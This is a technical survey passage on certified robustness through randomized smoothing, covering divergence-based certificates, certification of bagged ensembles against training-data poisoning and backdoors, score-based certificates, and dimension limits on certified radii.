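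The framework could have certified these uniform-noise models just as well. The original and shifted noise distributions have equal density wherever their cubes overlap, so the likelihood ratio is always zero, one or infinity, and every threshold from 1 upwards gives the same divergence. Total variation alone therefore gives a tight certificate, and its radius of γ(θa − θb) matches the formula that Yang and colleagues used and credited to Lee and colleagues.

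Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, offered another general framework for non-Gaussian noise. It treats certification as functional optimization, keeping the noise distributions fixed and searching over base classifiers, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues keep the classifier's probabilities fixed and search over distributions. A proof in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* bounds the average of max(λ − u, 0), where u is the likelihood ratio. Because u averages 1, this equals H(λ) + λ − 1, so it carries the same information as a hockey-stick divergence with threshold λ, which links the two frameworks. Zhang and colleagues used their framework to study how changes to the noise that make the smoothed classifier more robust can also make it less accurate.

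### Hockey-stick bounds for other noise

In 2026, Rose and Oprea supplied many of the calculations missing in 2020. They give hockey-stick divergences in closed form for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and label flipping, which replaces a value with a random one from a fixed list. Laplace noise has a closed form when the perturbation is in only one coordinate, the worst case for l1. For other perturbations, they combine the coordinates' likelihood ratios numerically.

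Flipping noise shows the practical difference. Dvijotham and colleagues had published its Rényi divergence but not its hockey-stick divergence. If an attacker changes s input values, the likelihood ratio can take only 2s + 1 different values, so the hockey-stick divergence is a short sum. For the black-and-white image from earlier, with θa = 0.9 and noise that flips each pixel with probability 0.4, the KL certificate covers any six changed pixels and the hockey-stick certificate covers any ten.

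Hockey-stick divergences don't add across independent noise sources, but Rose and Oprea found a way to combine two. For each likelihood ratio Λ that the first source can produce, they calculate the second source's H at threshold β/Λ, then average the results under the attacked distribution. When the first source is label flipping, this average is again a finite sum. This method lets them certify attacks that change both an image and its label, using different noise for each.

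### Certifying models trained on poisoned data

Rose and Oprea needed these formulas for a harder problem than defending against a perturbed test image. Their attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and in some cases can also perturb the test image. The smoothed classifier's input is therefore the whole training set and the test image.

The defence trains thousands of networks, each on k training examples drawn at random with replacement (bagging) and then noised, and the networks vote. A direct Neyman–Pearson calculation would have to cover n^k possible draws from n training examples. Rose and Oprea avoid this by using the fact that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their matching parts. Here, the divergence for each part depends only on how many poisoned examples the draw contains. With Gaussian noise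 and an l2 limit of ε per example, a draw with s poisoned examples acts like a single Gaussian shift of ε√s/σ standard deviations.

Suppose 1% of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are poisoned, and each network trains on 100 draws. About 63% of the networks train on at least one poisoned image. A certificate based on bagging alone has to count all of their votes as controlled by the attacker, so it fails. If the attacker moves each poisoned image by at most 1 and σ is 0.5, the total variation bound falls from 0.63 to 0.48, which is enough to certify a prediction with a lead of at least 0.963.

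This advantage disappears quickly as the attacker's limit grows. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea certified far more poisoning with a limit of 1 than with no limit, but with a limit of 2 the result was nearly the same as with no limit. The formula predicts this, because at σ = 0.5, moving one poisoned image by 2 already produces a total variation of 0.95, which is close to complete control of the network trained on it.

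The noise comparison used MNIST with l1, l2 and l∞ limits, set so that all three implied the same l2 limit. Gaussian noise was the most reliable. Uniform noise was competitive only with l1 limits and less than 1.2% poisoning, and Laplace noise did slightly better than Gaussian only with l1 limits and at least 1.5% poisoning. Bagging without noise always had the highest accuracy when there was no poisoning to certify against.

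For backdoor attacks, Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the entire training set and does no bagging. On MNIST-17, the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, RAB had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poisoning, while their method kept over 45% at 2%. RAB struggles because it must certify against the combined size of all the attacker's changes. At 0.5% poisoning, the attacker changes 65 images by an l2 distance of up to 1 each, for a combined length of about 8, but with σ = 1, a vote of 10,000 networks can certify a length of only about 3.

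Adding noise to labels beat plain bagging only on the two tasks with two classes. On one of these, MNIST-17, it certified some predictions against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, the noise harmed training more than it improved the certificate.

The ensembles take a lot of computation, since each one contains 10,000 small convolutional networks for MNIST or 1,000 larger ones for CIFAR-10. The certificates take little computation. BagFlip, a 2022 defence that combines bagging with flipping noise, needs preprocessing that grows as d³ + k²d², where d is the number of pixels in an image and k is the number of draws. Rose and Oprea's version grows as k²ε², where ε is the number of pixels the attacker may change in each image. With 784 pixels, 100 draws and ten changed pixels, these expressions equal about 6.6 billion and one million, ignoring constant factors.

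### Where looseness remains

Rose and Oprea recover several earlier certificates exactly. For bagging without noise, they get the known condition that θa − θb must exceed twice the probability that a draw contains a poisoned example. For RAB's threat model, in which the attacker has one l2 budget for the whole training set, the certificate reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula. Rose and Oprea also reproduce BagFlip's certificate, but show that it may not be tight. The averaging step is exact only if one can tell from the noisy training data which examples were drawn. BagFlip's proof in effect gives the base learner this information, but real learners don't have it, so they may be more robust than either certificate guarantees.

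Laplace noise has another problem with l2 perturbations, because no single perturbation is the worst at every threshold. Rose and Oprea cover all the perturbations with one larger shift. For a single MNIST image, this shift changes each of 28 pixels by the attacker's full l2 budget, so it is more than five times as long as any perturbation the attacker can use.

For uniform noise, the bound is exact for l1 and l∞ perturbations and loose for the norms in between, though the looseness is negligible for l2. On one MNIST image at θa = 0.9, the upper and lower limits on the l2 worst case differ by less than 0.1%. The certified l2 radius is small because uniform noise is a poor defence against l2 perturbations. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the radius is about 0.03, compared with 0.641 for Gaussian noise.

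## Using the full distribution of scores, and the paper's experiments

The certificates described so far count the label of each noisy input as one vote, so a narrow misclassification counts as much as a completely confident one. Most classifiers also output a score for each label, and the scores usually add up to 1. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore gave a second certificate, the full-information certificate, which uses the whole distribution of these scores under the smoothing measure.

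### Specifications and the theorem

A specification is a bounded function ψ that assigns a number to each noisy input. The certificate holds if the average of ψ is at least zero under every distribution in the divergence ball. For comparing the top label with a rival, ψ is the top label's score minus the rival's. The smoothed classifier then returns the label with the highest average score instead of the one with the most votes. Other choices of ψ express other properties. If ψ is the top label's score minus 0.7, the certificate guarantees that the label's average score stays at or above 0.7.

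In Rose and Oprea's restatement of the theorem, the certificate holds exactly when the largest value of

κ − Σ λᵢτᵢ − E[f_λ*(κ − ψ)]

is at least zero, where κ can be any real number and each λᵢ any non-negative one. The average E is over μ(x), τᵢ is the bound on the i-th divergence, and f_λ is the sum of the functions fᵢ weighted by λᵢ. The star denotes the convex conjugate: f*(s) is the largest value of su − f(u) over u ≥ 0.

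The formula comes from the attacker's problem, which is to choose a likelihood ratio u for each noisy input so that the average of uψ is as low as possible. The ratio u must average 1, and the average of fᵢ(u) can't exceed τᵢ. The theorem replaces these constraints with multipliers, using λᵢ for the i-th divergence limit and κ for the requirement that u average 1. Once the multipliers are fixed, the attacker's best u depends only on the value of ψ at that noisy input, and the conjugate gives the result. Any κ and non-negative λᵢ give a valid lower bound on the attacked average, so a user can stop searching once one choice gives a non-negative bound.

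For KL divergence, f_λ*(s) is λ exp(s/λ − 1), and the best κ has a simple formula. Substituting it leaves one condition, which must hold for some λ > 0:

−λ log E[exp(−ψ/λ)] − λτ ≥ 0.

With t = 1/λ, this becomes τ ≤ −log E[exp(−tψ)]. The exponential gives extra weight to noisy inputs on which the top label scores poorly, and t controls how much.

If the base classifier outputs only a label, ψ takes only the values 1, 0 and −1. The average of exp(−tψ) is then θa exp(−t) + θb exp(t) + 1 − θa − θb, which is smallest when exp(t) = √(θa/θb). This gives the same KL limit on τ as the information-limited certificate. In the running example, exp(t) is 3 and the limit is 0.511, as before. The two certificates also agree for every other f-divergence, because the theorem uses ψ only through an average, which the probabilities of the three values determine. The full-information certificate can therefore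 improve on the information-limited one only if the base classifier gives graded scores.

### When scores help

Suppose there are two labels and every noisy input gets scores of 0.6 and 0.4. A certificate based only on these averages must also hold for a base classifier that gives the top label a score of 1 on 60% of noisy inputs and 0 on the rest, so under Gaussian noise it certifies a radius of only 0.25σ. A certificate based on the full distribution can use the fact that ψ is always 0.2, which reduces the KL condition to 0.2 − λτ ≥ 0. For any finite τ, a small enough λ satisfies this condition, so every radius is certified.

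This example overstates the gain from using scores. The top label wins on every noisy input, so θa is 1 and counting votes would also certify every radius. Scores improve on votes when the base classifier makes its mistakes with low confidence. Suppose 90% of noisy inputs get scores of 1 and 0, while the other 10% get 0.4 and 0.6. The vote is 90:10, as in the running example, but ψ falls only to −0.2 on the mistakes. An attacker has to raise the share of mistakes to 83%, instead of 50%, to change the prediction.

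For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' argument extends to scores without any convex optimization. It applies separately to each set of noisy inputs with ψ at or above some level s. After a shift of r standard deviations, the average of ψ is at least

−1 + ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(ψ ≥ s)) − r) ds, from s = −1 to s = 1.

This bound is tight because a base classifier whose score changes only along the direction of the shift can attain the worst case at every level at once. The table compares the certified radii for the hesitant classifier at σ = 0.5.

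| Information used | Proof | Radius if known exactly | Radius from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | KL | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Votes | Tight | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average scores | KL | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average scores | Tight | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Distribution of scores | KL | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Distribution of scores | Tight | 1.12 | 0.87 |

Using scores gives a smaller certified radius than using votes when the network's mistakes are confident and its correct answers hesitant. With ψ at 0.2 on 90% of noisy inputs and −1 on the rest, even the tight full-information radius is 0.16, compared with 0.64 from votes. The two methods smooth the same network into different classifiers, and which is more robust depends on the network.

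*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that using the distribution of scores gave better guarantees than a naive method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Sampling and cost

The theorem needs only averages under μ(x), so a user can estimate them by running the base classifier on noisy copies of x. The estimate needs a confidence bound, because rare noisy inputs with very low scores can dominate the average of exp(−tψ). The last column of the table uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of scores. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, this bound allows for 0.6% of noisy inputs having the worst possible score even if none of the samples do.

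That allowance considerably reduces the certified radius. If all 100,000 samples give scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the KL certificate covers about 0.90σ, whereas its radius would be infinite if the distribution were known. Counting votes on the same samples certifies 3.8σ. The advantage of scores also shrinks with fewer samples. For the hesitant classifier, the tight radius from scores exceeds the one from votes by 0.24 with 100,000 samples, but by only about 0.06 with 1,000.

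According to Yang and colleagues, the full-information algorithm computes many moments of the base classifier within a convex optimization and is 100 times slower than methods that use only the top label's probability. Those methods reduce to a formula or a lookup table, whereas this one solves a new optimization problem for every image. It also needs a separate specification for each rival label, or 999 on ImageNet, although these can share samples. If the factor of 100 applied to all of the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed per ImageNet image, a single certificate would take about three hours. The KL version should be much faster, since it needs only a one-dimensional search over stored scores.

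### Experiments by Dvijotham and colleagues

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the framework on several image classification tasks and one audio classification task, against several classes of perturbation. They report improving on the state of the art in "computation time or certified robustness", which doesn't imply that any one certificate was both faster and stronger on the same task.

For Laplace noise, these experiments produced the radii that Yang and colleagues criticised as too loose.

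### Hayes's experiments with other noise and norms

Hayes published more detailed experiments in a separate 2020 paper. He used KL divergence and generalized Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z/σ|^s). This noise is Laplace when s = 1, Gaussian when s = 2, and close to uniform when s is very large. Hayes matched s to the norm of the perturbation, for example using s = 3 to defend against l3 perturbations.

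The tests covered 400 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples per image. The base classifiers were residual networks trained on the same noise. For l2 perturbations, the certificates were always stronger than Lecuyer and colleagues' and about equal to Li and colleagues'. For l1 perturbations, they were slightly weaker than Lecuyer and colleagues', and Li and colleagues' were the strongest.

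The l1 result understates the radius that KL divergence can certify. Hayes bounded the KL divergence for Laplace noise by ε/b, which omits the correction exp(−ε/b) − 1. At θa = 0.9, this bound gives a radius of 0.51b, compared with 1.10b from Lecuyer and colleagues' formula and 1.61b from Li and colleagues'. The exact KL divergence gives 1.21b, which is larger than Lecuyer and colleagues' radius.

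Hayes also ranked divergences for Gaussian noise and two labels, placing Rényi first, then chi-squared (the Hellinger divergence of order 2), with KL lower. Part of this ranking comes from an error in the table of divergences, which gives the KL divergence between two Gaussians as ‖δ‖²/σ², twice the correct value. With the correct value, KL and chi-squared certify exactly the same radius, 1.01σ at θa = 0.9. Rényi divergence of the best order still certifies a slightly larger radius.

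To see how much robustness the certificates missed, Hayes attacked 400 CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent, a standard method for finding small adversarial perturbations. The attack averaged its gradients over 1,000 noisy copies of each image and found adversarial perturbations 2 to 2.5 times as long as the certified radius. Hayes could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. For two labels, the tight radius is only about 1.25 to 1.35 times the KL radius, so a tighter proof from the same probabilities would have closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from a weak attack or from networks more robust than the worst case.

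The results for l3, l4 and l5 perturbations certify many images at visible radii, but they cover fewer perturbations than those norms suggest. With s = 4, the KL divergence depends on both the l4 and l2 norms of the perturbation, and Hayes set the same limit on both. A perturbation's l4 norm is never larger than its l2 norm, so the l4 limit excludes nothing more, and the certificate covers only an l2 ball.

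At θa = 0.99, Hayes's method of reporting gives an l4 radius of 0.78σ. But an attacker limited only in l4 can spread the perturbation over many pixels and make its l2 norm much larger, so the same KL bound certifies only 0.12σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.045σ on ImageNet. Hayes did argue that the certified lp radius shrinks towards zero as p grows, unless the noise becomes too strong for any classifier to work.

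### The dimension barrier

Yang and colleagues proved that this problem can't be solved by choosing better noise. They called a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions. First, whenever a base classifier gives a label with probability at least 1/2 + s at one input, that label must have probability at least 1/2 at every input within distance ε. Second, for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, there must be a base classifier and a label whose probability differs by at least ℓ between the two inputs. The second condition excludes noise so strong that it makes different images indistinguishable.

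When s is small enough compared with ℓ, a useful scheme for the lp norm in d dimensions has an ε of at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). This bound shrinks as 1/√d for l∞ but stays constant for l1 and l2, so the radius can't grow with image size in those norms. Yang and colleagues note that their l1 radii were of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

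The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions, with total variation as the distance between distributions. In l∞, an attacker can change all d values at once, and the perturbation is no larger than if only one had changed. But the total variation distance tends to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of changes when they are made in random directions. If the map keeps distant images distinguishable, changing many values together must therefore move the distribution a long way, which helps the attacker.

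For an ImageNet image, 1/√d is about 0.0026, less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d for every lp norm, so different noise can improve only the constant. The theorem also covers schemes that choose a different noise distribution for each input, such as Dual Randomized Smoothing. Yang and colleagues proved it for two labels, but it applies to current multi-class certificates too, which treat the top two labels separately. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a method designed for many labels could do better.

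### Can more information get past the barrier?

The barrier applies to certificates that use only the top label's probability, so Yang and colleagues suggested collecting more information about the base classifier and gave the full-information certificate as an example. If the classifier outputs only labels, though, the full-information certificate is no stronger than the information-limited one, so the same barrier applies to it.

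The theorem doesn't apply to graded scores, but the number of samples still limits what can be certified. Suppose the base classifier gives the top label a score of 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image. At a failure probability of 0.001, those samples can't rule out that it gives the rival label a score of 1 on a half-space containing 7 in 100,000 noisy inputs. Shifting the image by 3.8σ toward that half-space raises the share to one half. If the shift changes every pixel value by the same amount, that amount is only 0.0049 at σ = 0.5, or 1.25 brightness steps. No certificate based on those samples alone can guarantee the label against larger shifts, however it uses the scores.

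Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), point out that even when the certified radius is nearly optimal, the region it covers can be arbitrarily small compared with the true safe region. For example, a linear classifier's true safe region is a half-space, but an l2 certificate covers only the ball that touches the boundary at the nearest point.

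Higher-order certificates use derivatives, such as how quickly the top label's probability changes as x moves. In the running example, the worst base classifier makes this probability fall by 0.1755 per standard deviation of movement, the fastest rate possible. If the measured rate is that high, the base classifier must be linear, and the gradient's direction determines the safe half-space. A zero gradient rules out that linear classifier. In the worst remaining case, the mistakes lie in two half-spaces on opposite sides of x, each with probability 5%, and the certified radius rises from 0.641 to 0.822.

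The gradient can be estimated from the same noisy samples as the vote, but a simple average has too much random error. For an ImageNet image, this error alone would give an average over 100,000 samples a length of about 0.39, more than twice that of the largest possible gradient. Splitting the samples into two halves and taking the dot product of the two estimates cancels most of the error. The dot product estimates the gradient's squared length, which is at most 0.031, with a standard error of about 0.0008 when the true gradient is zero.

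Another way to add information is to assume something about the base classifier's structure, as Lee and colleagues did for decision trees. The certificate then no longer covers every model, which was what made smoothing attractive. In 2026, Rose and Oprea used the information-limited certificate for their guarantees against poisoning, and left open whether properties of the dataset or the base learner could strengthen those guarantees. Each extra sample in their setting requires training another network, so a certificate that needs a precise estimate of the score distribution would take a lot of computation.
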